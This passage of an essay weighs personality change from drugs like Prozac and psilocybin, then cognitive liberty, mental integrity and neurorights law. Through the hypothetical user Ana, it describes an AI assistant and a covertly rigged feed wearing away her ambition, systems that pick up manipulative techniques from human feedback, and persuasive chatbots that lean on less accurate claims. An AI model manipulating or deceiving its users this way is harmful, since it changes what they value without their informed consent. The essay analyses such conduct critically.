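Within weeks Tess was going on three dates a weekend and had stopped thinking about the lover. She stood up to the union, and her employer gave her a large pay rise. She also lost some old friends, felt less responsible for people in trouble and moved further away from her mother than she had ever lived. After about nine months she stopped taking the drug and continued to do well. Eight months later, although she wasn't clearly depressed, she rang Kramer to ask for it back, saying "I am not myself."

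Tess complained of feeling inhibited and subdued, which was perhaps how she had felt on imipramine when she said she was herself again. She had lived in something like that state for most of her adult life. Prozac had changed which feelings she counted as her own, and this change outlasted the drug, so Kramer couldn't have found out what the old Tess thought just by stopping the pills.

Kramer wrote the prescription, but he had doubts about what he called "cosmetic psychopharmacology", the use of drugs to make healthy people's personalities more attractive. Tess described her "loss of seriousness" as a relief. Kramer saw that someone else might regard her guilty care for her mother as a virtue that the drug had weakened. He wondered whether she would also give up her voluntary work in the housing projects where she grew up. She didn't, and he came to suspect that he had an arbitrary preference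 for melancholy people.

Others had the opposite experience. The Marginalian (2013) quotes a woman who started taking Zoloft, a similar drug, when she was young and still working out what interested her. Unlike Tess, she didn't have thirty years of life before the drug to compare with. She couldn't separate her "real" thoughts and emotions from the ones the drug gave her, and this left her feeling bereft.

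### Was the new Tess really Tess?

One familiar objection to mood-altering drugs is that they hide the true self. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* explains that this objection assumes people are most themselves when nothing has altered them. The best-known critics of Prozac made more careful arguments.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, discussed the question in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). It imagined a young man at a party who takes Ecstasy and tells a stranger that he loves her and wants to marry her. His love isn't based on anything he knows about her, and he will disown it when the drug wears off, so the Council called it fake. It treated Prozac and other SSRIs differently. These drugs make more of the chemical messenger serotonin available in the brain, and they work over weeks without implanting any particular emotion. Sally, another of Kramer's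 patients, was painfully shy until she took Prozac, won a promotion and married. The Council said it would be "wrong and unfair" to claim that such people live falsely. But it thought Sally's husband might reasonably wonder whether they would still love each other if she stopped taking it.

The bioethicist Carl Elliott, in *Happiness and Sadness* (2002), his testimony to the Council, cast doubt on what patients like Tess say. He had heard bodybuilders on steroids and people who wanted a healthy leg amputated say the same thing, that they were becoming who they really were. Elliott concluded that this is how people now talk about their lives, and that it reveals little about the drugs. If he is right, "I am not myself" is good evidence that Tess preferred her life on Prozac but poor evidence that Prozac uncovered a true self. The same caution applies to patients who say that a drug has taken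 their real self away.

In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), David DeGrazia replied to the critics that people partly decide who to become, rather than only discovering who they are, and that someone can be true to herself while changing herself. *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?* adds that genes and social circumstances limit this self-creation.

DeGrazia's argument supports Tess's second course of Prozac better than her first. The first time, Kramer was trying to restore her to her former self, and neither of them expected a new personality. The second time, she knew what the drug did to her and asked for it. Ana is like Tess before the first course. She chose to be calmer, so the calm could count as self-creation, but she didn't know that this choice might also mean losing her ambition.

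In *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005), Erik Parens argued that the two sides have more in common than they think, because both want people to be authentic. Critics tend to see the self as a gift to be grateful for, and enthusiasts tend to see it as something to create. Parens considers both attitudes reasonable. According to the British Society for Literature and Science's review of his later book, *Shaping Our Selves* (2017), he compares them to two lenses that nobody can look through at once, so a thoughtful person has to keep switching between them until it is time to act. This explains why both sides can seem right about Tess, but not which attitude a doctor should adopt when a patient asks for a prescription.

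### What the drugs do to traits

Kramer's evidence came from individual cases, and better evidence came later. Tony Tang and colleagues, in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), randomly assigned 240 depressed adults to the SSRI paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. They wanted to know whether the drug changed personality itself or whether people describe themselves as less anxious and more sociable once they stop being depressed.

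The placebo group helped to answer this. Its members' depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, found that the effect on neuroticism remained after the researchers accounted for other psychological symptoms. Paroxetine may relieve depression partly by making people less neurotic. Cognitive therapy also changed personality more than placebo did, so drugs aren't the only treatment that can do this.

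But Ana isn't ill, and the evidence about healthy people is weaker. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012), Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues gave another SSRI or a placebo to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. After four weeks, neuroticism had fallen slightly on one questionnaire in those taking the drug, but the difference from placebo could have been due to chance, and a second questionnaire showed no sign of an effect. The trial was short and the dose modest, but it doesn't support the idea that an SSRI would quickly turn a healthy worrier into a calm person.

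Some people on these drugs say they feel less of everything. In a 2017 survey led by the British psychiatrist Guy Goodwin, 46% of 669 patients taking antidepressants reported some emotional blunting. Depression can also numb people, and patients with more symptoms reported more blunting, so the drugs don't account for all of it. An experiment that Christelle Langley and colleagues published in 2023 avoided this problem by using 66 healthy volunteers. After at least three weeks, those taking escitalopram responded less than those on placebo to feedback about which choices were rewarded. A drug could plausibly weaken ambition this way, since ambitious people work for rewards, but the experiment measured choices in a laboratory task, not what people wanted from life.

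Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, seemed to be a more dramatic example. *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin* (2011) linked a high dose to greater openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that the 2011 study had 52 healthy participants and that their openness remained higher 14 months later.

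The finding has not held up well. Rocha, Rossi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* that it came from pooling two trials, the first of which had found no significant change when analysed alone. The same research group later ran a placebo-controlled trial and again found no effect on openness. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) compared the two drugs in 59 depressed patients, all of whom also had psychological support. Openness rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the increase may have come from the support or from recovery.

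The most interesting result for Ana comes from *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 89 healthy adults took a placebo or a single dose of 10 or 25 mg of psilocybin. None of the five personality traits differed between the psilocybin and placebo groups one week or twelve weeks later. But people who took psilocybin said they had come to accept themselves and appreciate life more, and those on the lower dose said they cared less about worldly achievement. That last difference was a quarter of a point on a scale from −2 to +2, and the higher dose didn't clearly produce it.

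These reports about values are weak evidence. Most participants could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, the questionnaire asked them to judge their own change, and there were so many comparisons that some differences would appear by chance. Separate tests of empathy and social responsibility showed no effect. Still, if something like this did happen to Ana, a personality test would not detect it.

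### New wants from a Parkinson's drug

The clearest evidence that a drug can create a want comes from neurology. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Many take drugs that imitate dopamine, called dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole. Some who had never cared for gambling start to gamble compulsively after they begin taking these drugs.

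In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling in 5.0% of 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada, compulsive buying in 5.7%, binge eating in 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5%. At least one of the four affected 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. That study measured patients at a single point in time. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients, some for five years or more. They estimated that about half of those who ever took an agonist would develop such a problem within five years, compared with about 12% of those who never did. Doctors didn't assign the drugs at random in either study, but the compulsions gradually went away in patients who stopped taking agonists, which makes it hard to attribute them to the disease alone.

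Patients who came off the drugs have often been appalled by what they had wanted. Didier Jambart, a Frenchman who gambled away his savings while taking ropinirole, stopped gambling after he stopped the drug and spent years suing the manufacturer. In 2012 an appeal court awarded him nearly €200,000. But the neurologist Rivka Inzelberg has collected cases of patients who began to paint or write intensely during treatment, and some of them valued their new work highly. Whether a drug helped produce a want evidently doesn't determine whether the person will disown it.

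Most of the gamblers are easier to judge than Ana. Many were ashamed of the urge while they had it, so they had a second-order desire to be rid of it, and their families could see the damage. They also judged the urge after the drug had gone. Ana isn't ashamed of being calm, has run up no debts and is still using the system when she gives it nine out of ten.

Even with these advantages, doctors were slow to notice the link with gambling. Pramipexole and ropinirole reached the American market in 1997, but neurologists did not widely recognise the link until the mid-2000s. They asked patients about tremor and stiffness, and few patients would volunteer that they had lost their savings at a casino.

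### Can calm be a mistake?

Elliott's main objection to Prozac is that it may be used to treat a predicament as an illness. This objection doesn't depend on the idea of a true self. He borrows an example from the novelist Walker Percy, in which two men in a New Jersey suburb both have rewarding jobs and good relationships, but one feels at home in his life and the other feels homeless. The first man would score better on a depression questionnaire, but Percy thought the second might be responding correctly to an empty way of living. If so, treating the second man as a patient would be a misunderstanding of his situation.

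This rests on the idea that feelings can fit or fail to fit their circumstances. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, and to grieve something is to see it as a loss, so either feeling can be mistaken in roughly the way a belief can. A drug that removes fear but not the danger makes a person calmer and less accurate. The Council's example was Augustine's grief at his mother's death. It worried that someone who took a pill to suffer less than he should might be giving the person he had lost less significance than she deserved.

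The philosopher Guy Kahane developed the argument in a 2011 essay, *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*. If there are reasons to feel one way rather than another, the fact that a pill would make someone feel better doesn't show that she has reason to. But a person can also be sadder or more frightened than her situation warrants, and a drug might correct that. Tess seems to be an example, since on Prozac she could consider the union leaders' complaints on their merits instead of taking them as personal attacks.

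Other things matter about a feeling besides whether it fits. A surgeon's fear of killing the patient may be accurate, but everyone is better off if she doesn't feel it during the operation. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have warned against confusing whether an emotion fits with whether it would be good to have. A background mood is also harder to assess than an emotion because it isn't about anything in particular.

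Some of Ana's anxiety was fitting, because she badly wanted the promotion and might not get it. But the risk probably didn't warrant lying awake every night, so a system that reduced her worry until she could sleep might have made her anxiety fit the risk better. After three months, though, she no longer wants the job, and her calm about it is fitting too, because nothing she cares about is at stake. By this test, her calm is a mistake only if the promotion is worth caring about whether or not she cares. Whether it is depends on what is good for a person, and fit can't resolve that dispute.

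The idea is more useful for judging how the system controls her mood. Suppose it holds her calm at seven out of ten, which may be sensible on an ordinary day. She will still be at seven when her sister falls ill or her employer goes bankrupt, because a fixed set point stops her feelings from responding to events. Whether bad news still upsets her would be a better check than her average calm.

### Why should the starting point be the standard?

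Most of these objections compare the changed person with the person before treatment. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord challenged this habit in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks that raising a quality such as intelligence would have bad consequences, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming that the present level is the best available, or close to it, and must explain why. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way.

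Anyone who thinks it would be bad for Ana to have less ambition should consider giving her more. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the amount she happened to have on the first day was just right. Her ambition came from her genes, her parents and her first boss, and nothing in that process was designed to produce the ideal amount.

The test also applies to later Ana. She would decline to have her old drive restored, but she would presumably also decline to become even more placid. Her contentment may come partly from the same bias.

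Bostrom and Ord accept that some people can give the explanation. Change can be disruptive or risky, and evolution may have set some qualities near a good level. The most important objection for Ana's case is that we can have reason to keep something valuable because it already exists. G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism, and Jacob Nebel (2015) argued that it could make some apparent status quo bias rational. A parent wouldn't exchange her child for a slightly more gifted one, even if she doesn't think her child is the best possible. Similarly, Ana has spent years studying and choosing jobs because of her ambition, so she may want to keep it as it is even if she doesn't think its level is ideal.

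This reply doesn't give the unaltered person any special authority. A woman who has built ten years of her life around who she became on Prozac could use it to justify staying on the drug. It gives Ana a reason to refuse on the first day, but after enough years of calm it would also give her a reason to refuse to go back.

### What the argument settled

The participants nearly agreed that a person's chosen change can be her own even when a drug helps to produce it. DeGrazia argued for this, and the Council largely conceded it for SSRIs. The dispute also showed that the distinction between treatment and enhancement is of limited use by itself. Brey (2008) explains that treatment usually means restoring people to normality or health, and enhancement means taking them beyond it. Tess took the same drug both times, first for depression and then, in Kramer's own view, mainly for her temperament.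 The label may affect whether an insurer pays and how much risk a doctor will accept, but it doesn't establish whether the change was good for her or whether she would have agreed to it had she known. Kramer also noticed that the line moves, because psychiatrists tend to widen a diagnosis when a drug turns out to help people just outside it.

The dispute didn't settle what to do when a treatment changes the standard by which the patient judges it. Tess's two statements about being herself can't both be the measure of her treatment, and after thirty years of argument there is no agreed way to choose between them. The philosophers also had little evidence about the question that matters most for Ana, whether a treatment for mood can remove something a healthy person cares about, because the trials measured symptoms and traits far more often than commitments.

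A pill also can't observe the person who takes it and adapt to her, and this limitation protects her. Prozac couldn't detect that Tess was pleased and alter its chemistry to please her more. Kramer observed her, and he could feel uneasy about the changes he saw and discuss his dilemma with her before he prescribed the drug again. Because every capsule of a given dose is the same, researchers can also test the drug on some people and learn something about its effects on others. A system that adjusts itself to each user's reactions may treat Ana in a way it never treated anyone in a trial.

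## What do cognitive liberty and mental integrity protect?

A drug company has to show regulators what a pill does before doctors can prescribe it, but a company that sells a calming chatbot usually doesn't have to do this unless it claims the chatbot treats an illness. Ana therefore has to rely mostly on her rights, and it isn't obvious which ones apply.

*Cognitive liberty* is a claimed right to decide about one's own mind, both to change it and to refuse changes to it. *Mental integrity* is a claimed right against significant interference with one's mind without consent. Usage varies a good deal. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) notes that several authors use "cognitive liberty" for roughly what it calls mental integrity.

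### Changing one's own mind and having it changed

The idea of cognitive liberty dates from around 2000, when the American campaigners Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire argued that a government that bans psychedelics is deciding which states of mind its citizens may have. They also opposed forcibly medicating defendants to make them fit for trial. Christoph Bublitz later developed the idea into a legal concept that includes a right to alter one's mental states with drugs or devices and a right to refuse such changes. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed cognitive liberty as one of four new rights, along with mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

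The legal scholar Nita Farahany brought the idea to a wider public in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She describes cognitive liberty as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, and would protect it by updating existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. She wants people to be free to sharpen their minds or dull them, for instance by weakening a painful memory, and to be free from monitoring and manipulation by employers and governments.

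When a state bans a drug or forces someone to take one, the freedom to change and the freedom to refuse both support the demand that the state leave the person alone. They no longer support the same demand when someone asks a company to change her. Ana exercised her freedom to change when she asked for calm, and a regulator who banned the assistant to protect her would be restricting that freedom. But she made one decision, while the company's system made thousands about what to tell her and when to soothe her, and each of those was a change made to her by someone else. Over the three months, she made herself calmer, but the company took away her ambition.

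The freedom to change oneself also doesn't oblige anyone to help. When the German patient wanted to be a little happier, his neurologist was free to refuse. *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, however, suggests that cognitive liberty should in principle include equal access to ethically acceptable neurotechnologies. On that view, a company that turned Ana away for her own good might owe her an explanation.

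Both rights protect the mind a person has now, which creates a difficulty once the change is complete. Suppose the company discovers in April what its system has done and quietly starts to revive Ana's ambition. The rights that should have protected that ambition in January now protect her contentment. She hasn't asked for the reversal and would object to it, so the company would be interfering with her mind again, even though it partly shaped that mind. Similarly, a surgeon who has removed the wrong kidney can't put in a new one without asking the patient. The company can tell Ana what happened, offer to help and pay compensation.

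The proposed right to psychological continuity protects a person's sense of being the same self over time. It would help someone who woke from surgery feeling like a different person, but it doesn't fill this gap, because Ana doesn't feel any break in her sense of self. A gradual change that comes with a sensible-sounding explanation is the kind least likely to cause such a break.

### What counts as interference?

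Douglas and Forsberg approach mental integrity through the more familiar right to bodily integrity. If an intruder enters your bedroom and injects you with a little sterile saline, he wrongs you even if you never feel any effect, and the wrong is worse than if he had only entered the room. They also describe a barista who thinks a regular customer looks low and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee. In a second version, the customer looks wheezy and she slips in an asthma drug. She is equally secretive in both cases, and both drugs help him for a few hours. Douglas and Forsberg still find the antidepressant worse, or at least wrong in a further way, because, they argue, it interferes with his mind as well as his body.

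Not everyone will share this intuition, and someone who does could explain it differently, for example by the risk that a lifted mood will affect the customer's decisions that morning. But the example gives some reason to doubt that only harmful changes count, because the customer feels better.

Ienca and Andorno do require harm. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) reports that, under their proposal, an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent and results in physical or psychological harm. This would give Ana very little protection. Honest coaching and a rigged feed affect her neural signals only through her eyes and ears. The stimulator acts on them directly, but she agreed to have it, and a psychologist who examined her afterwards would find her calm and sleeping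 well.

The Italian philosopher Andrea Lavazza's definition is much wider. According to *On Neurorights*, he holds that people should control their own minds and brain data, and that nobody may read, share or change either to condition them without permission. The rigged feed clearly violates that standard, and so would a good deal of advertising.

With these definitions, it is hard to say how large an effect on someone's mind has to be to count as an infringement. Douglas and Forsberg observe that waving a hand near someone's arm, so that the hairs quiver, doesn't infringe bodily integrity. They expect some mental influences to be just as trivial, but they don't set a threshold. The European Court of Human Rights protects mental integrity under the right to private life, which it applies only when the effects are "sufficiently adverse". Ligthart finds this too vague and asks whether making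 people happier, more attentive or less aggressive would count as adverse at all. The court applies a strict standard to bodies. Swabbing the inside of someone's cheek against his will infringes his rights, even though it takes seconds and doesn't hurt. If the standard for minds were equally strict, people would have a claim against anyone who annoyed them.

A per-person threshold works badly for feeds and chatbots. In the experiment on X, a week of altered feeds changed people's warmth towards the other party by about two degrees on a hundred-degree scale. No court would compensate one person for a shift that small, but a platform that caused it in fifty million voters would have done something important. Slow changes raise a similar problem. A judge who considered each evening of Ana's conversations separately might find nothing significant, so the right would have to cover their accumulated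 effect.

### Does it matter whether the change bypasses reasons?

In 2014 Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination, which includes protection against severe interference with one's mind. They distinguished *indirect* interventions, which a person perceives through the senses and processes psychologically, from *direct* ones, which reach the brain by some other route. All conversation is indirect on this account, while drugs and electrodes are direct. Ligthart explains that the distinction is supposed to matter because people can question an argument before it changes their beliefs, but have no such control over an electric current applied to the brain.

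Bublitz's own example of the psychedelic screen, which works much like a pill, shows that the route an influence takes into the mind is not enough to classify it. Subliminal images are also indirect, since they enter through the eyes, but the viewer has no chance to question them. The rigged feed is even harder to classify. Ana sees every post and can think about it as long as she likes, but she can't question the selection because she doesn't know about it.

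Thomas Douglas has since proposed a test that doesn't depend on the route. *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarises his view that people have a right against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Brain stimulation without consent is the clearest case. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas argues that some purely psychological influences also infringe this right, such as subliminal images and computer-game loot boxes, whose random prizes train players to keep paying.

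To apply this to Ana's feed, suppose the new job would have suited her perfectly. The app would still have shown her the same contented people who had quit their jobs, because it chose posts for how calm they made her. Her ambition would have faded whatever the job was like, so the process as a whole looks insensitive to reasons. A defender of the company could reply that the part inside Ana's head was sensitive to reasons, since she read the posts and drew a reasonable conclusion from them. The verdict depends on whether the process includes the app's selection of posts. Leaving that out would be too convenient for the company, because it is the only part the company controlled.

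A change that bypasses someone's reasons isn't wrong by that fact alone, but it does require their permission. In another of Douglas and Forsberg's cases, a housemate who is training as a neuroscientist notices your sore leg, sneaks into your room and relieves the pain by holding magnets just above your scalp. This is wrong, but it would have been kind if she had asked first. People don't need Ana's permission to argue with her, because she can reject an argument, but they do need it to put a current through her brain.

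A right to mental integrity may also fail to protect people from false claims. The most persuasive chatbots in the political experiments relied on less accurate factual claims. A voter who reasons carefully from false claims has not had her reasoning bypassed, so rules against deception have to protect her.

### The parity argument

The philosopher Neil Levy argued in *Neuroethics* (2007) that the boundary of the skull has no moral importance in itself. He built on the *extended mind* thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Otto consults it as readily as other people consult their memories, so Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is literally part of his mind.

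Levy drew a strong and a weak principle from this. The strong principle holds that the mind extends into the things people use to think, so altering those things is morally on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. The weak principle holds that our reasons for objecting to a change in someone's brain count equally against a change in her surroundings, to the extent that they apply there. It doesn't assume that the mind extends beyond the brain.

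Even the weak principle creates problems for much of the debate about neurotechnology. If the objection to Ana's stimulator is that it took away something she cared about without warning, the feed did that too. If the objection is that she couldn't notice or resist the effect, most people in the experiment on X also said they hadn't noticed the altered feed affecting them. Conversely, someone who doesn't object to three months of coaching that ends an ambition can't object to Ana's stimulator merely because it is inside her head.

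Levy's critics can point out that the means often matter. Douglas and Forsberg observe that telling someone a disgusting story until he retches doesn't infringe his bodily integrity, while spiking his drink to make him retch does. The weak principle is compatible with this, because it allows for differences in risk, awareness and control. Under it, people need only argue from those differences instead of from the location of the device. The principle leaves open whether we should worry more about feeds or less about electrodes.

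The strong principle would change the scope of the right. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the extended mind thesis would mean for mental integrity. Suppose Ana's assistant keeps a list of her goals, and she relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. If the assistant deletes the promotion from the list because she hasn't mentioned it lately, on the strong view the company that runs the assistant has altered her mind, even though her brain is unchanged. Most lawyers would treat the deletion as a data issue.

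### The case against new rights

Few people deny that minds deserve protection, but there is disagreement about whether new rights, often called *neurorights*, would add any. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, urges caution until lawyers have examined what existing human rights protect. A round table held by the Council of Europe and the OECD in November 2021 concluded that specific neurorights might be important one day but that it could be premature to develop them. According to *Consent in flux*, Bublitz thinks the proposals express real concerns, many of which existing rights can address. He has also warned that a new right can weaken old ones by implying that they never covered the matter.

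The critics seem to be winning this argument. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* reports that the Neurorights Foundation, the best-known campaign for such rights, has removed from its website a mission statement calling for new human rights. The foundation's *Advocacy* page now describes an effort to clarify and further interpret international law.

The campaigners reply that existing treaties leave gaps, as Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) argued in *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*. Douglas and Forsberg's housemate illustrates one. She never touches you, so the law of bodily integrity may not cover her use of magnets. Ligthart, who prefers to work with existing rights, accepts that courts have decided few cases on mental integrity and that its scope remains unclear. An existing right that nobody has applied to a problem may protect people no better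 than having no right. For Ana, the right's content matters much more than whether it is new.

A more damaging complaint is that the definitions are vague. Some are framed in terms of "mastery" or "control", but people have little control over their minds. They can't concentrate at will or drop a belief because it is inconvenient, and most thoughts come to mind unchosen. Ligthart cites Hazem Zohny and colleagues, who conclude that such definitions must be about freedom from interference by others, which leaves open what counts as interference.

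Defenders can answer that legal rights usually start out vague. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention bullying at school or defamation in the press, but the Strasbourg court has ruled that the right to private life covers both. The law also already handles some mental injuries. English prosecutors can treat a recognised psychiatric illness, but not mere fear or distress, as actual bodily harm if they have expert evidence. Courts could extend this approach, but they need cases to do so, and people who are content with what happened to them don't bring cases.

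The remaining worry is that a serious right against mental interference would forbid ordinary persuasion. This worry is strongest for freedom of thought, because international law makes that right absolute. Governments may restrict how people express their beliefs for good reasons, but they may never restrict thought itself. If every influence on a person's thinking infringed an absolute right, election campaigns would be unlawful.

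Bublitz avoids this by limiting the right to influences that undermine self-determination to a degree unreasonable in a society whose members constantly talk to and depend on one another. Ligthart starts with a broader right against significant mental interference and allows justified exceptions. Whether an interference was direct or harmful would then help decide if it was justified, not whether the right applied. Courts already treat privacy this way, since a police search infringes the right but may still be lawful. A company can't claim the public purposes that justify a police search, so in Ana's case Ligthart's approach would put more of the burden on the business to show that she had agreed.

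### What existing law requires

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention protect freedom of thought. In 2021 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed, interpreted this as including freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. The UN Human Rights Council has since noted in a resolution that some uses of neurotechnology might modify or manipulate thoughts and so affect this right. What Shaheed's interpretation protects depends mostly on which alterations count as impermissible, and courts have done little to define that.

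Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity" and requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it doesn't readily give Ana a claim against a company. The European Convention also binds states, but it can require them to protect people from one another.

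Chile has gone further than any of these. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* describes how its Congress approved a constitutional reform on physical and mental integrity in 2021. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect both, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company stored his recordings and that he couldn't access them without a paid licence. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device. The ruling was the first of its kind, but it concerned the recording of brain activity, and Girardi didn't allege that the headset had changed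 him.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to Ana's problem. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

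The company doesn't have to intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines discuss systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training because human feedback rewards them, which is what happened in the experiments with simulated users. A lawyer could therefore make a case against the rigged feed, because it was covert and Ana would have applied for the promotion without it. But to prove significant harm, the lawyer would probably have to point to the salary she missed, because the Act doesn't obviously count losing an ambition as harm when the person is glad to be rid of it. The case would be much weaker if the promotion had come with no more money.

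The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medicine and safety. But it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so an assistant that guesses Ana's tension from the content of her messages falls outside the definition.

American states have drawn a similar line. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. All four laws concern how companies collect, use or share measurements of the nervous system. Colorado's applies only to data that a company uses, or means to use, for identification. California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so it treats a headset's reading that Ana is anxious as sensitive, but its neural data rules don't apply if a chatbot infers the same thing from what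 she types. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for rules based on use instead, which fits the parity argument better.

Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data. But it has to proceed case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration is responsible for. Different agencies would therefore oversee Ana's stimulator and her chatbot, even if both had the same effect on her.

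Laws on companion chatbots deal with conversation directly. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York requires companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California requires these reminders only for children, but companies must also notify adults who could reasonably think they're talking to a person. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An early version of California's bill would also have stopped operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

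UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, after negotiating over a draft by an expert group that Farahany co-led. According to Infomediu (2025), it entered into force on 12 November, though it doesn't bind governments as a treaty would. CADE Project's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the recommendation draws attention to products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency and calls for clearer oversight of them. Unusually, this addresses what a product does to someone as well as what information it obtains about them.

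UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz wants the industry to be accountable in the way restaurants are. In UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), she points out that a diner who falls ill after a meal can complain without knowing how to cook. But people complain only about harm they notice. A user would notice headaches from a headset, whereas Ana would say she was satisfied.

### Two documents from autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published its statement on neuro-AI (systems that combine AI with neurotechnology). The statement, on the Ethics Advice Mechanism's website, focuses on the whole infrastructure of sensors, models, cloud services and business practices behind neuro-AI devices rather than on single devices. It compares this infrastructure's potential to that of large language models, which it describes as shaping their users' thoughts,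 emotions and preferences. It also addresses effects that build up as the technologies advance and combine.

The Group's recommendations are narrower than the problem it describes. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five: stronger protection for neurodata and for inferences drawn from it, responsible development of AI models trained on brain data, protection against disproportionate control where such data affects important decisions, more public capacity to govern the field, and a review of how well existing EU law fits. Most of these concern brain data, and the most specific ones would not cover a system that changed people's preferences through text alone.

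The UN Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly, A/81/351, concerns neurotechnology in justice systems. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes a brain-wave test that Indian police have used since the 2000s. A suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced it. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing people to take a related test violates their protection against self-incrimination.

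In his report, António Guterres addresses both reading and changing minds. *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology* (Klawans, 2026) presents the report mainly as a warning about reading minds, and *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) leads with the possibility that prosecutors could use recordings from a gaming headset. On changing minds, Guterres recommends that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neuromodulation in the administration of justice, along with any use of neurotechnology for social control or "coercive behavioural conformity". His recommendations don't bind governments, and they don't cover a customer who chooses to download an app.

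### Which rules govern the direction of change?

The table sorts these rules by whether they limit how a person may change, rather than the data a company collects or the methods it uses.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly governs | Limits on the direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Binding on states | Coercion and impermissible alteration | None stated |
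| EU Charter, Article 3 | Binding on EU bodies, and on states applying EU law | Interference without consent | None stated |
| Chile's amendment | In force | Brain activity and brain data | None beyond respect for mental integrity |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Manipulative and deceptive techniques | Only where significant harm is likely |
| State neural data laws | In force in at least four US states | Collection, use and sharing of data | None |
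| New York and California companion laws | In force | Disclosure and safety protocols | Away from suicide and self-harm |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted, not binding | Neurotechnology in general | A warning about dependency |
| A/81/351 | Recommendations only | Neurotechnology in justice systems | Against enforced conformity |

Lawmakers have a good reason not to regulate the direction in which an AI changes people's dispositions. A government that listed the traits an AI may encourage in its citizens would be claiming much of the power that freedom of thought is meant to deny it. For example, officials who thought ambition was good for the economy could require assistants to preserve it. The exceptions are mostly cases where people easily agree, such as suicide, or where they object to anyone imposing a direction at all.

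Rules about data are also simpler to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company kept a recording, or check a notice on a screen. To find out whether an assistant has made its users less ambitious, she would need a long study of a kind nobody has yet done. Unsurprisingly, when the OECD took up the subject in October 2026, it produced a paper on governing neurodata, as LaCasse describes in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*.

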